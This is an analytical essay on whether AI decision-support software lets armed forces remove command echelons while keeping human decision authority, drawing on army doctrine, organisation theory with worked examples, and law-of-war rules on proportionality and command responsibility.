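# Human decision authority and the removal of command layers in AI-assisted armed forces

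## Command layers, staffs and the human decision-maker

The chain of command is the line of commanding officers through which orders travel from the top of an armed force to the bottom. On 12 November 2023, air force leaders from the United Arab Emirates, Italy, Australia, the United States, India, France, Japan and other countries met in Dubai to discuss what artificial intelligence means for military leadership. *Top air force officials ponder new leadership styles as AI takes root* (Gosselin-Malo, 2023) reports that most of the senior officers there favoured shorter chains. Brigadier General Azzan Al Nuaimi, who commands the UAE's air warfare and missile centre, told the audience that top-down, "hierarchy-based decision making" no longer suits operations in which information moves fast. He also wanted a balance between trusting AI and human decision-making. Officers and analysts now commonly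 favour having fewer command layers while keeping human authority intact.

However, the consensus is a reporter's interpretation of the discussion, and the officers' own remarks support it only loosely. Air Vice Marshal Glen Braz of the Royal Australian Air Force spoke of delegating more decisions in fast fights where communications fail. FlightGlobal also reports his warning that people will need machines to make sense of the growing volume of data in time. Lieutenant General Luca Goretti, chief of staff of the Italian Air Force, mostly wanted forces to share data. An air force can do all of this without closing any headquarters, and none of the officers in either news report named one to close. The setting probably encouraged large claims, because the programme, DIACC's *Leadership Transformation* (2023), promised "change in an AI-driven world" and had executives from Raytheon, Lockheed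 Martin and Boeing introducing the sessions.

Gosselin-Malo quotes a dissenter, Mick Ryan, a retired Australian Army major general who does not appear on that programme. Ryan granted that AI might compress some chains of command, but not always. "Sometimes we may use it to slow down decision-making," he said, to think more strategically. His objection has merit because faster software does not necessarily lead to faster decisions. If software does in one hour what used to take a staff a day, the commander can issue the order 23 hours earlier or spend those 23 hours comparing options.

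### From company to corps

Armies nest small units inside larger ones. Each level with its own commander and headquarters is a command layer, or echelon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives these figures for the US Army:

| Layer | Commander | Main components | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Captain | Two to five platoons | 60–200 |
| Battalion | Lieutenant colonel | Three to five combat companies and a support company | 400–1,000 |
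| Brigade combat team | Colonel | About seven battalion-sized units, three of them infantry or armour | 4,000–4,700 |
| Division | Major general | Two to five brigade combat teams, plus aviation, artillery, engineer and logistics brigades | 12,000–16,000 |
| Corps | Lieutenant general | Two to five divisions, plus support brigades | 40,000–100,000 |

Three commanders stand between the general at corps and the captain of a company. The names of these layers vary less between armies than their sizes do. A British division generally has three brigades, while a Chinese one may have up to 25,000 people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Modern Military Force Structures*. "Abolishing the division" can therefore mean different things in different armies.

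Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to seize a river crossing. The brigade's staff (the officers and soldiers who gather information, plan and write orders for the commander, but do not command) then works through a fixed sequence of steps. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual, lists seven: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action, analyzing them, comparing them, getting one approved, and producing orders. Analyzing the mission means working out what the order demands, with which troops and against whom. A course of action is a detailed option for carrying out the mission, such as crossing at the ford by night, or at the bridge behind an artillery barrage. The commander picks one, the staff writes it up as an order, and each battalion that receives the order begins the same kind of work one level down.

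The manual's diagram shows three warning orders going out during the process, so battalions can start work before the order is finished. Because planning at neighbouring levels overlaps, abolishing the brigade would save less time than the brigade spends planning.

Most of the work comes before the commander's decision. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's staff handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, devotes sixteen pages to mission analysis, twenty to analysis of courses of action, and two to approval. Page counts are a crude measure of work, but they show where software might relieve people while leaving the decision to the commander. The work also takes practice, and Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, writes that US training centres consistently see better results from staffs that trained in the method beforehand.

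### Command and control, commander and staff

Software can do far more of the control in "command and control" than of the command. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. It belongs to a person, never to a headquarters. Control means regulating forces so that they carry out the commander's intent. It includes collecting reports, tracking where units are, and calculating how fast a column moves and how much fuel it burns. A brigade commander's decision to cross a river at dawn despite the casualties she expects is command, while checking at 4 a.m. that her battalions have reached the bank is control.

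Countries define command and control slightly differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Australian version, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and their job is to decide and lead. Control, in this version, is a limited authority over part of another organisation's activities.

A staff has no authority of its own and acts for its commander. Under the U.S. Army manual, however, commanders should delegate routine decisions to staff members they trust, so staff officers regularly make decisions themselves, such as which convoy gets the road first. This delegation spreads decision authority, the legal and organisational right to make a given decision, through a headquarters, but commanders remain legally and ethically responsible for what their subordinates do. Software that takes over staff work will probably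 also take over some of the small decisions that staff officers make, even where the commander keeps every large one.

### Removing a layer and thinning a staff

Thinning a staff means keeping a headquarters but reducing the number of people in it. Removing a layer means abolishing one level of headquarters, so that the level above it directly commands the level below it. People who argue for "flatter" or "leaner" command often conflate the two, and then treat evidence for thinning staffs as evidence for removing layers.

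A simplified division shows the difference between shrinking staffs and removing a command layer. If each commander directs four subordinate units, the division has 4 brigades, 16 battalions and 64 companies. Halving each brigade staff leaves that structure unchanged, but abolishing the brigades leaves the division commander directing 16 battalion commanders instead of four brigade commanders. The army could distribute the units more evenly by regrouping the companies into 8 large battalions of 8 companies each, but this would still double the span of control, the number of subordinate units that one commander directs, for the division and battalion commanders. In general, a force of N companies with k steps between its commander and the companies needs an average span of N^(1/k), so removing one step raises the required span to N^(1/(k−1)). The increase is steeper on the real US figures,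 because four brigade combat teams of about seven battalions each have 28 battalions in total, not counting the division's aviation, artillery, engineer and logistics brigades.

The manual quotes General Sir Ian Hamilton's 1921 rule that an average brain copes with three to six others, which is a maxim rather than a measured limit on a commander's span. More usefully, it explains that beyond some number of units, a commander stops considering each one separately and starts treating them all as one inflexible mass. The only cure is to group them again, which recreates the layer, but every extra layer slows the passage of information up and down. The manual adds that the faster a situation changes, the fewer subordinates a commander can supervise closely. If AI speeds up the fighting, it therefore gives conflicting reasons to remove layers and to keep spans narrow.

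Armies have good reason to thin their command posts with or without AI, because large ones are easy to find and hit. However, a small headquarters may not be able to control everything it is supposed to.

Delegation, which Braz was talking about in Dubai, moves a decision to a lower level without removing any headquarters or staff officers. For example, a division can let its brigades approve their own artillery strikes.

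### The decision cycle and the human's place in it

Officers usually argue about speed in terms of the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which the American colonel John Boyd devised. For example, a drone operator sees vehicles on a road (observe). An intelligence officer concludes that they are the enemy's reserve, heading for the river (orient). The commander chooses to shell them (decide), and the guns fire (act). The drone operator watches the result, and the cycle starts again. The side that completes the cycle faster forces the other to react to a situation that has already changed.

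Decision support systems are programs that gather data, assess a situation or recommend actions to a person who decides. Armed forces have used them since the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that these systems contribute mainly to the first three stages of the observe, orient, decide, act loop. The systems turn raw intelligence into a coherent picture (observe and orient), then generate and rank courses of action (decide). One of their examples is MetaConstellation, made by the American software company Palantir. It combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with social media posts, detects objects such as vehicles and, according to Palantir, alerts users when conditions they have set are met.

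Going through the decision cycle faster helps less if the orientation is wrong. In *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), Jack Shanahan expects AI to help most by enriching the observe and orient stages, before anyone decides. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, so he is hardly a sceptic of military AI. The advantage he has in mind is relative, so a force can gain it by disrupting the enemy's decisions as well as by speeding up its own. He also expects AI to give better and faster results in planning than during operations, at least in the near term.

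Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a system's actions. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, as when software proposes a target and the gun does not fire until an officer agrees. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts unless a person watching it intervenes, as when a ship's defensive gun fires at incoming missiles while an operator stands ready to stop it. A human is *out* of the loop when nobody can intervene, for example once a munition sent to hunt radars has lost its radio link and picks its own target. The US definition of an autonomous weapon, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, depends on whether the weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". By that wording, a weapon with a human on the loop can also qualify, because it can engage a target without the operator doing anything.

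None of the three phrases specifies which human is meant. A captain, a colonel or a general could give the approval, and a force could keep a person in the loop for every strike even if it abolished half its headquarters.

Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. An example is the order "Hold the bridge until dark so that the division can withdraw." If the enemy appears at a ford two kilometres upstream and the radio is dead, the battalion commander knows enough to move troops there without asking. The idea goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its overarching command philosophy, though Hepworth and colleagues note that Western armies differ considerably in how they apply it. Mission command seems well suited to a shorter chain of command because it lets a senior commander leave more to each subordinate,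 but technology can also work against it. The U.S. Army manual warns that equipment for watching lower levels tempts senior commanders to direct them in detail. Giving a general an AI-built picture of every company would increase that temptation.

### Four claims

The view from Dubai is that AI speeds up military decisions and reduces the number of people needed for staff work, so whole command layers can be removed, and that human decision authority survives the change. Each of these four claims can fail independently, although supporters tend to present each one as leading to the next.

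Even the opening claim needs narrowing before anyone can test it, because "AI", as Wood and colleagues complain, lumps together systems with quite different uses and faults. Software that finds tanks in drone footage saves no time for the officer writing the supply plan. Greater speed is not obviously better for the human, either. Senior officers at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence summit in Singapore, warned in May 2026 that AI is collapsing the time people have to decide, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*. They share the Dubai premise, but it alarms them.

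If the brigade at the river had software that drafted three sound courses of action in ten minutes, the decision would come sooner. The number of staff may not change at all, because people would still have to feed the system data, check what it produces and keep the command post running day and night, with spare people for when some are killed or the network fails. The staff might also use the time saved to examine thirty options instead of three, as Ryan suggests.

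Even if a brigade can manage with half its staff, the division may still need the brigade. Besides supervising staff work, the brigade commander gives full attention to seven battalions so that the division commander does not have to follow 28. Reducing the effort of staff work would raise the number of units a commander can follow only if staff work was what limited it, as it perhaps was in part. A general with excellent software may well handle eight subordinates where five used to be the most, but that is still far fewer than 28.

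Even if the force fights well without the brigade layer, someone must still make the brigade's decisions. If they pass to the division commander, each with a machine recommendation, she may approve them too quickly to think about them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, would make this worse. She would still hold legal and organisational authority, and a human would still be in the loop, but in practice the software's recommendations would determine the decisions. The fourth claim is therefore two claims, one about who holds the right to decide and one about whether that person uses it, and the second is much harder to check.

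Different evidence bears on each claim. Timed trials of planning software against human planners test the first but little else, because they don't involve closing a headquarters. Headcounts from exercises, wars and slimmed-down headquarters bear on the second. For the third, the most direct evidence comes from armies that have removed a layer, and organisation theory can suggest why it went well or badly. A newly announced reform shows only what an armed force intends. For the fourth, law and ethics establish what authority a commander has to keep, while experiments and surveys on machine advice show whether people in that position exercise any judgement. Wargames with AI-assisted staffs can provide evidence on the first, second and fourth claims at once, although the players know that no lives are at stake.

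## What organisation theory says a command layer does

A brigade headquarters gives its battalions closer attention than the division could. It also stops some bad plans before anyone carries them out and solves problems that the battalions cannot solve themselves. All of this takes time. An army that abolishes its brigades saves that time, but it must give these jobs to someone else or go without them.

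Economists and management theorists have modelled all of this, mostly with firms in mind. Simple arithmetic is enough to show where AI strengthens or weakens the case for removing a layer. The spans, minutes and percentages in the worked examples are illustrative and do not come from any real headquarters. Different inputs would give different answers.

### Dividing attention

The simplified division of 64 companies needs 21 headquarters in three layers if every commander directs four units, and 9 in two layers if every commander directs eight. The wider span saves 12 headquarters with their staffs, vehicles and radios, so it matters a good deal whether a commander can direct eight units as well as four.

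In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas made a mathematical case for limiting how many subordinates a superior has, based on counting relationships rather than people. A general with two brigades deals with each brigade commander alone (two relationships) and with each in the presence of the other (two more), and has to allow for how each gets on with the other (another two). With n subordinates the total is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1), which gives 44 relationships for four subordinates and 1,080 for eight. If a commander's workload is proportional to the number of relationships, going from four subordinates to eight makes it almost 25 times greater.

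The count is disputed because no general handles most of these relationships separately. Of the 1,080, 1,016 consist of the commander dealing with one subordinate while a particular combination of the others is present. Without them the formula shrinks to n², and going from four subordinates to eight raises the count from 16 to 64. Counting only the commander's one-to-one dealings with subordinates raises it from 4 to 8. Doubling the span from four to eight can therefore make the job 2, 4 or about 25 times harder, depending on which relationships are counted.

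Lyndall Urwick, who worked with Graicunas, applied the limit of five or six only to subordinates whose work interlocks. That condition is more useful to an army than the formula. Infantry, engineers and artillery crossing the same river depend on one another at nearly every step, while battalions guarding separate towns hardly do. The 1974 article *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* likewise exempts the lowest level of industrial supervision, where workers repeat one operation and the supervisor can judge their performance from output figures, though few army companies in combat have such regular work.

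Military writers have not agreed on how many units a headquarters should command either. In *More Tooth, Less Skull*, a monograph from the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Hoover (2012) reports that army guidelines typically put two to five manoeuvre units under a headquarters. Napoleon set the limit at five, while Clausewitz began to worry above ten. The Army's behavioural research institute objected that Graicunas's rule of five rests on "outmoded concepts of information processing", and supporters of AI-assisted command would say roughly the same today. Hoover wanted wider spans, with a fifth company in each battalion, but conceded that any particular ratio is largely speculative.

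Wide spans have worked when the subordinates needed little attention. *The "Virtual Corporation" and Army Organization* (Fukuyama and Shulsky, 1997), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Army, describes the battle of Jena in 1806, where Napoleon's headquarters controlled eight corps with no layer in between. Each corps was trained and equipped to fight on its own. On the day of the battle Napoleon failed to communicate with two of them, and a third won a separate battle at Auerstädt without his knowledge, so he was hardly directing all eight. His army shows that a commander can do without a layer by supervising less, which is different from using software to supervise more.

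### Time

Suppose an order has to pass through three headquarters. At each one, the staff works on it for 60 minutes, the commander takes 20 minutes to decide, and sending it on takes 10 minutes, so the whole process takes 270 minutes. Software that cuts staff work by 90% could shorten this, and so could abolishing one of the headquarters.

| | Three headquarters | Two headquarters |
|---|---|---|
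| Staff work takes 60 minutes | 270 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Staff work takes 6 minutes | 108 minutes | 72 minutes |

The software alone saves 162 minutes, and abolishing a layer alone saves 90. Once the army has the software, abolishing the layer saves only another 36, because the software has already shortened the delay that each layer causes. AI therefore reduces the time gained by removing layers, though officers often present it as the reason to remove them. The 36 minutes may still matter. If the enemy needs 90 minutes to react, cutting the time an order takes from 108 minutes to 72 lets it arrive in time.

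The software also makes human decisions a larger share of the total time. Three commanders spend 60 minutes deciding in both cases, which is 22% of the original 270 minutes but 56% of the 108 minutes with the software. An army in a hurry will notice that it could save 30 minutes by halving each commander's thinking time. That is nearly as much as it would save by abolishing a headquarters, and it is far easier to arrange, since the organisation chart stays the same.

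So far the example assumes that the remaining headquarters do no more work than before. This favours removing a layer, because each of them now directs twice as many units. If that raises staff work from 60 to 105 minutes per headquarters, two layers take as long as three did. With software, staff work could grow by a larger factor, from 6 minutes to 24, before the time saving disappeared.

For longer operations, US Army planners use the rule of thumb that a headquarters should take no more than a third of the time available and leave the rest to the units below. If a division has 72 hours until an attack, three successive headquarters can take 24, 16 and 10.7 hours, leaving the lowest level 21.3 hours. Removing one headquarters would leave it 32 hours, a useful 50% more time to rehearse, look at the ground and move ammunition. But if software let each of the three headquarters plan in a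 sixth of the time available to it instead of a third, the lowest level would have 41.7 hours with every layer still in place.

Warning orders weaken both calculations because they let headquarters plan in parallel. If each lower headquarters in the first example can do half of its 60 minutes of staff work early, three layers take 210 minutes and two take 150, so removing a layer saves 60 minutes instead of 90. If the lower headquarters could do all their staff work early, the saving would fall to 30 minutes, the time one commander takes to decide and pass the order on. In the second example, a company commander with a good warning order can start preparing during the first 50 of the 72 hours. However, much of the early work is wasted if the general picks a different course of action from the one the battalions expected.

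### Catching errors

Every headquarters that a plan passes through also gives someone a chance to notice that the plan is bad. People sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones, and the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) that the way an organisation connects its decision-makers determines how these mistakes add up. Their 1988 article, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, defines a hierarchy as a chain in which each level looks only at what the level below has approved, and the organisation accepts only what the top level approves. If the reviewer at each of n levels independently approves a proposal with probability p, the organisation accepts it with probability pⁿ.

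Say each reviewer passes 20% of bad proposals and 90% of good ones:

| Independent reviewers | Bad proposals passed | Good proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 90% |
| Two | 4% | 81% |
| Three | 0.8% | 72.9% |

Going from three reviewers to two lets through five times as many bad proposals, but it also approves about eight more of every hundred good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, and leaving aside the time and effort the review takes, the third reviewer is worth having only when approving a bad proposal does more than two and a half times as much harm as approving a good one does good. A proposal to bomb a building next to a hospital easily meets that test. A proposal to fire at an incoming missile probably doesn't, because rejecting a good one may mean losing the ship.

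AI has two opposite effects on how many command levels are worth having. Sah and Stiglitz proved that in their model the best number of levels falls when the proposals are better to begin with, and rises when evaluating them costs less. Planning software that drafts sounder courses of action would therefore justify fewer levels of review, but software that makes checking easier would justify more, since an extra check is worth adding when it takes little effort. People who argue that chains of command can be shorter because AI makes staff work easier generally overlook the second effect.

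The main model leaves out delay, although Sah and Stiglitz note that delay is worst in a hierarchy, of the structures they compare, because its reviews happen one after another. A committee whose members must all agree approves the same percentages of good and bad proposals as a hierarchy of the same size, and its members can review a proposal at the same time. However, the committee does more work. In the example, a three-level hierarchy gives the average bad proposal only 1.24 reviews, because the first reviewer rejects most of them, while a committee of three always gives it three. Cheap software makes the extra reviews more affordable, so an army could have three reviewers check a plan at once instead of sending it through three headquarters in turn.

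AI could also make each reviewer more accurate. If software helped every headquarters pass 95% of good proposals and only 5% of bad ones, two reviewers would pass about 90% of the good and 0.25% of the bad. They would do better than three unassisted reviewers on both counts, so an army could drop a layer and still make fewer mistakes.

Additional reviewers produce these gains only if they judge independently. Suppose the battalion, brigade and division all defer to the same software, and it is as fallible as one of the original reviewers. The organisation then passes 20% of bad proposals whether it has one layer or three. If the reviewers all defer on the same half of the proposals and judge the rest independently, three of them pass 10.4% of the bad ones and two pass 12%. Removing a layer then does little harm because it was already catching few bad proposals that the others missed. An army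 in that position would gain more by giving one headquarters the raw reports, or a different system, than by debating how many headquarters to keep. Experiments on automation bias, not this theory, can show how often officers actually defer to machines.

Even without machines, it is a strong assumption that reviewers judge independently. A colonel who knows that two generals will review a plan after her may well review it less carefully. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that an organisation's structure can affect how carefully its members judge, though they show that under certain conditions it need not.

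### Summaries and exceptions

Information also travels upwards, and each layer condenses it on the way. The economist Roy Radner, in a 1993 model, treated managers as processors who each combine reports one at a time but can work in parallel. Under this model, if each report takes one minute to read, a general working alone would need 64 minutes to read the reports from the 64 companies. With spans of four, the 16 battalion headquarters read four reports each at the same time, the brigades then read four summaries each, and the general reads four more, which takes 12 minutes in total. Spans of eight remove a layer but raise the total to 16 minutes, because the general and each remaining headquarters have eight reports to read instead of four.

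Headquarters also add a fixed delay for deciding and sending, however many reports come in. In this example, two layers are faster than three only if the fixed delay is more than four times as long as it takes to read one report. AI that reads and summarises quickly makes that condition easier to meet. This is a better argument for linking AI to fewer layers than the usual appeal to general speed, because it identifies reading as the step that has to get faster.

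Armies also do not have to widen every span equally. Keren and Levhari's *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979) works out which spans minimise the combined cost of wages and delay. It finds that spans should generally widen towards the bottom of the organisation, where most of the supervisors are, so a wide span saves the most salaries. As time becomes more important relative to wages, the best spans become more similar, until they are equal at every level. A peacetime ministry trying to cut posts and a wartime army trying to save hours could reasonably want differently shaped hierarchies, even with the same software.

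A headquarters answers questions as well as summarising. Luis Garicano argued in 2000 that hierarchies exist because knowledge is expensive to acquire. Teaching everyone to solve the common problems and a few people to solve the rare ones costs less than teaching everyone everything. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues set out a simplified version in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2013), in which workers solve a share F of the problems they meet and refer the rest to a manager. If answering all of one worker's problems would take a fraction h of the manager's time, the manager can support 1/(h(1 − F)) workers.

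Suppose the manager is a brigade commander, that handling every problem one battalion meets would take all of her time (h = 1), and that each battalion refers 20% of its problems to her. She can support five battalions. If software helps the battalions solve half of the referred problems themselves, they refer only 10%, and she can support ten. A permanent video link instead makes each referral quicker to handle. It might halve h, in which case she could also support ten battalions if they asked no more often than before. But battalions that can ask easily have less reason to work things out themselves, and if they begin to refer 40% of their problems, she can again support only five.

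Bloom and colleagues tested these predictions on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 their interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from head office, who decided on hiring and new products, and how many people reported to them directly. They then matched the answers to records of each firm's software. Databases that showed plant managers orders, stocks and finances were associated with more decisions being made at the plant, and internal communication networks with fewer. Both associations were about 0.19 standard deviations in size. Computer-aided design and manufacturing tools were associated with more autonomy for workers and more direct reports for plant managers. The networks had no clear effect on the number of direct reports, which the theory allows.

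Because firms that already prefer to delegate might buy different software, Bloom and colleagues also used a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading database supplier, SAP, has its headquarters. Firms nearby were more likely to have such a database, for reasons that probably had little to do with how they delegated, and the link with autonomy held. The study has limits as evidence about armies. Its median plant had 153 employees, the plants did not face enemy jamming, and the survey measured autonomy and spans of control but not how many management layers were removed.

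Its main lesson still applies, because military AI includes both kinds of tool. A planning tool in a battalion command post resembles the database, since it helps people solve problems where they arise. A shared picture that shows the corps commander every company's position resembles the communication network. If an army buys both, they may push its structure in opposite directions.

Newer models include AI directly, and their results differ from the simple story. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), Ide and Talamàs model firms that can use AI agents either as workers or as the "solvers" to whom workers bring hard problems. Using AI as the solver frees human experts, but in an army the solver is usually a commander. A battalion that takes its hard questions to software instead of to the brigade has replaced part of the brigade commander's judgement, which the officers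 in Dubai said they wanted to keep.

Generative AI also makes mistakes that look like correct answers, so someone who knows the subject has to check its output. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds these mistakes and the need for checking to Garicano's model. In the model, AI can automate or assist the work of either workers or experts, and in all four cases spans of control first narrow as AI improves and widen only later. When AI automates workers' tasks, the firm at first needs fewer workers but about as many experts. In the other three cases, the firm can employ less knowledgeable workers, who then refer more problems to experts. Xu and colleagues conclude that flattening a hierarchy in advance is counterproductive because it removes experts when more exceptions are reaching them.

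That is a serious warning for an army considering abolishing its brigades as soon as useful planning software arrives. But the model only partly fits an army. It has only workers and experts, and its spans of control change partly because firms hire different people, whereas an army with 64 infantry companies will not usually disband half of them because its software has improved. The part about checking is the most likely to apply. If junior staff can produce ten times as many plans but cannot tell the good ones from the bad, their seniors will have more checking to do.

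In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, Farach (2026) describes a limit on how far spans can widen, even with excellent AI. Each subordinate takes up a fraction of a manager's time. AI can shrink the routine part, but a minimum fraction f remains for consequential decisions that a person still has to make, so the span can approach 1/f but never exceed it. The 64 companies can manage with two layers only if the span reaches eight. If each subordinate unit needs an eighth or more of its commander's time for decisions that software cannot take over, no amount of software will remove the need for a third layer.

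Nobody has measured that floor, in firms or in armies, and Farach says he assumed it. He also cites two studies in which firms became flatter after adopting AI, one of them covering more than 3,100 American public companies. These studies are the best support from research on firms for the third claim from Dubai, that whole layers can go. But *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) cautions against concluding from the evidence on company hierarchies that AI must reduce management layers in every firm. A company that cuts too many layers can also hire managers again, which is easier than rebuilding a brigade headquarters during a war.

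### Judgement and the pull to the centre

Military theorists have been less interested in spans of control than in what commanders do with information. In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld described two ways for an army to cope when it has less information than a task demands. It can increase its capacity to process information, or it can arrange its units and the task so that it needs less. Van Creveld preferred the second approach, which Napoleon used when he organised his army into self-sufficient corps. AI mostly increases processing capacity, but a headquarters with more capacity tends to want more information. If it can follow every company, it will soon expect reports from all of them, and the additional requests will reduce the 90% saving in staff work.

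Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reach a related conclusion from economics in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, the good data and judgement people need alongside it become more valuable. A machine may estimate a 70% chance that the enemy has mined a bridge, but somebody still has to decide whether saving six hours by using it is worth the risk. If machines produce many more such estimates, commanders face more of these decisions. The argument is a reason to keep command layers to the extent that they contain an army's experienced judgement, but it is compatible with a much smaller staff.

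In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson applies a similar distinction to the observe-orient-decide-act loop. He argues that people who quote John Boyd on speed have neglected orientation, which for Boyd depends on experience, culture and fresh information. Machines that learn from past data cope badly with unprecedented situations, which an enemy works hard to create. Boyd also held that higher levels of command have a slower rhythm than lower ones, and that the cycle lengthens as a commander tries to control more levels and more issues. On that view, a general who takes over the brigades' decisions slows the loop down, even if every report arrives instantly. Johnson relies on theory and historical analogy and offers no measurements. His description of AI as static and confined to narrow tasks fits the systems of 2022 better than current ones,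 but the point about the general's workload does not depend on that description.

Pushing the decisions down also has problems. Johnson doubts that junior commanders can run the whole loop alone while also judging whether the software is reliable and its advice ethical. He warns that leaders under pressure may start to act against their superiors' intentions. When an army abolishes a brigade, the brigade's decisions have to go up to the division or down to the battalions, and "flattening" describes both.

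Much of the arithmetic above also assumes that one person makes a headquarters' decisions. In *Command* (2019), a study of how generals have led divisions since the First World War, the sociologist Anthony King argues that command has become collective. He says operations are now so complicated that a general shares decisions with deputies, staff officers and subordinate commanders, although the general remains responsible. If King is right, a commander's span depends partly on the team around her, and a good team might let her direct more units. But cutting staff could then reduce her span, because some of the people removed were helping to command. A reform that both removes a layer and halves the remaining staffs would leave weaker teams with more units to direct.

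The U.S. Army's manual warns of the temptation to direct lower levels in detail, which also arises outside armies. Bloom and colleagues give the example of ambassadors, who once acted almost as viceroys because letters home took so long, and who now rarely make major decisions. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) fear the same for military commanders. They write that when a general can see the battlefield live and reach nearly every unit, the role may change from a coach who guides the team to a chess player who moves the pieces. Political leaders and top commanders might bypass both the levels in between and the staff officers who would have advised them.

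Some centralisation comes from practical need rather than meddling. Fukuyama and Shulsky list functions that tend to draw authority upwards in any army, including artillery support, supply, medical evacuation and intelligence. When two battalions want the same helicopter, someone above them has to choose. Long-range precision weapons add to this pressure, because someone has to allocate scarce munitions and keep aircraft out of the path of shells. Fukuyama and Shulsky still thought that information technology might make flatter structures workable, and suggested that the US Army reconsider the Pentomic division, its 1950s attempt to do without one echelon. They wanted routine supply data to bypass some headquarters, whose commanders would step in only when something went wrong.

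They also identified a drawback that none of the formulas includes. Officers learn to command large formations by first commanding smaller ones, so future generals get less practice in an army with fewer layers. Automating supply so that it bypasses the middle levels has a similar effect, since officers there no longer learn how supply works. Johnson makes the same complaint about generals who intervene from afar, because their juniors get no experience of hard decisions and will need it when the enemy cuts the communications link. To compensate, Fukuyama and Shulsky proposed more training, with much more detailed command post exercises.

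## The legal and moral case for human decision authority

An army that abolishes its brigades could hand some of their decisions to software. Lawyers and philosophers give four main reasons for keeping such decisions with people. These reasons differ in what the human decision-maker must do, and only some are relevant to how many headquarters an army needs.

### The duties of an attacker

The law of war puts three main duties on an attacker. Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality rules out an attack if the likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means taking every feasible step to verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be wrong. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses the main precautions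 to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States never joined the protocol but accepts the core duties.

The argument for a human decision-maker is that proportionality requires a judgement, such as whether destroying one ammunition truck is worth four civilian deaths, and that a person must make it because only people owe legal duties. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes Kathleen Lawand, who headed the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross: "It is humans who apply the law and are obliged to respect it."

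That conclusion goes slightly further than the premises support, because a person can owe a duty and still use a machine to carry out part of it. A commander who relies on radar to locate an enemy gun breaks no law if the reliance is reasonable. But someone has to judge whether it is reasonable in this attack, which requires some knowledge of how the software fails, the location, and the purpose of the attack. The purpose is the hardest of these to leave to a machine, because the value of hitting the truck depends on what the commander plans to do next.

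The protocol sets no number of reviewers and no minimum rank. Switzerland tried to set a minimum rank when it ratified in 1982, declaring that the precautions bound only commanders at battalion level and above, but it withdrew this reservation in 2005. Britain holds that the duty to cancel an attack falls on whoever has the authority and practical possibility to do so. Under either reading, an army can do without brigades. But if it hands their approvals to more junior officers, those officers also take on the legal judgement, and a battalion commander usually has fewer lawyers and analysts to help than a brigade commander.

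### Superiors who could have known

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a commander for crimes her forces committed. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires that she had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. How much a commander must be able to know has been controversial since 1945, when a US military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that American attacks had wrecked his communications with many of those troops.

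The doctrine of command responsibility supports human authority because the threat of punishment restrains a force only if some superior has real knowledge of what it does and power to stop it. The doctrine is awkward to extend to software because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and software has no criminal intent. If software mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher, there may be no crime for the superior to answer for, though she might be guilty of a separate charge of reckless attack.

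This argument supports a middle layer more than the other three do. A general with 28 battalions has fewer chances than a colonel with seven to notice that one of them has begun shelling villages. Software could give her better information but worsen her legal position, since a prosecutor could argue that she should have known about every strike that appeared on her screen. She would then be responsible for much more than she could follow. Abolishing the brigade also removes an officer whose duties include investigating and reporting violations.

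### Someone to answer for a death

Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. If a weapon chooses its own target and kills a family, the engineer may say she could not have foreseen the deaths, and the commander may say he did not choose the target. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and some conclude that it is wrong to fight with weapons that create one.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, thinks military justice can already close the responsibility gap. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he points out that armed forces distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. He would extend these distinctions to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a system. An engineer who followed the protocols in good faith would bear a different responsibility from one who ignored a known fault.

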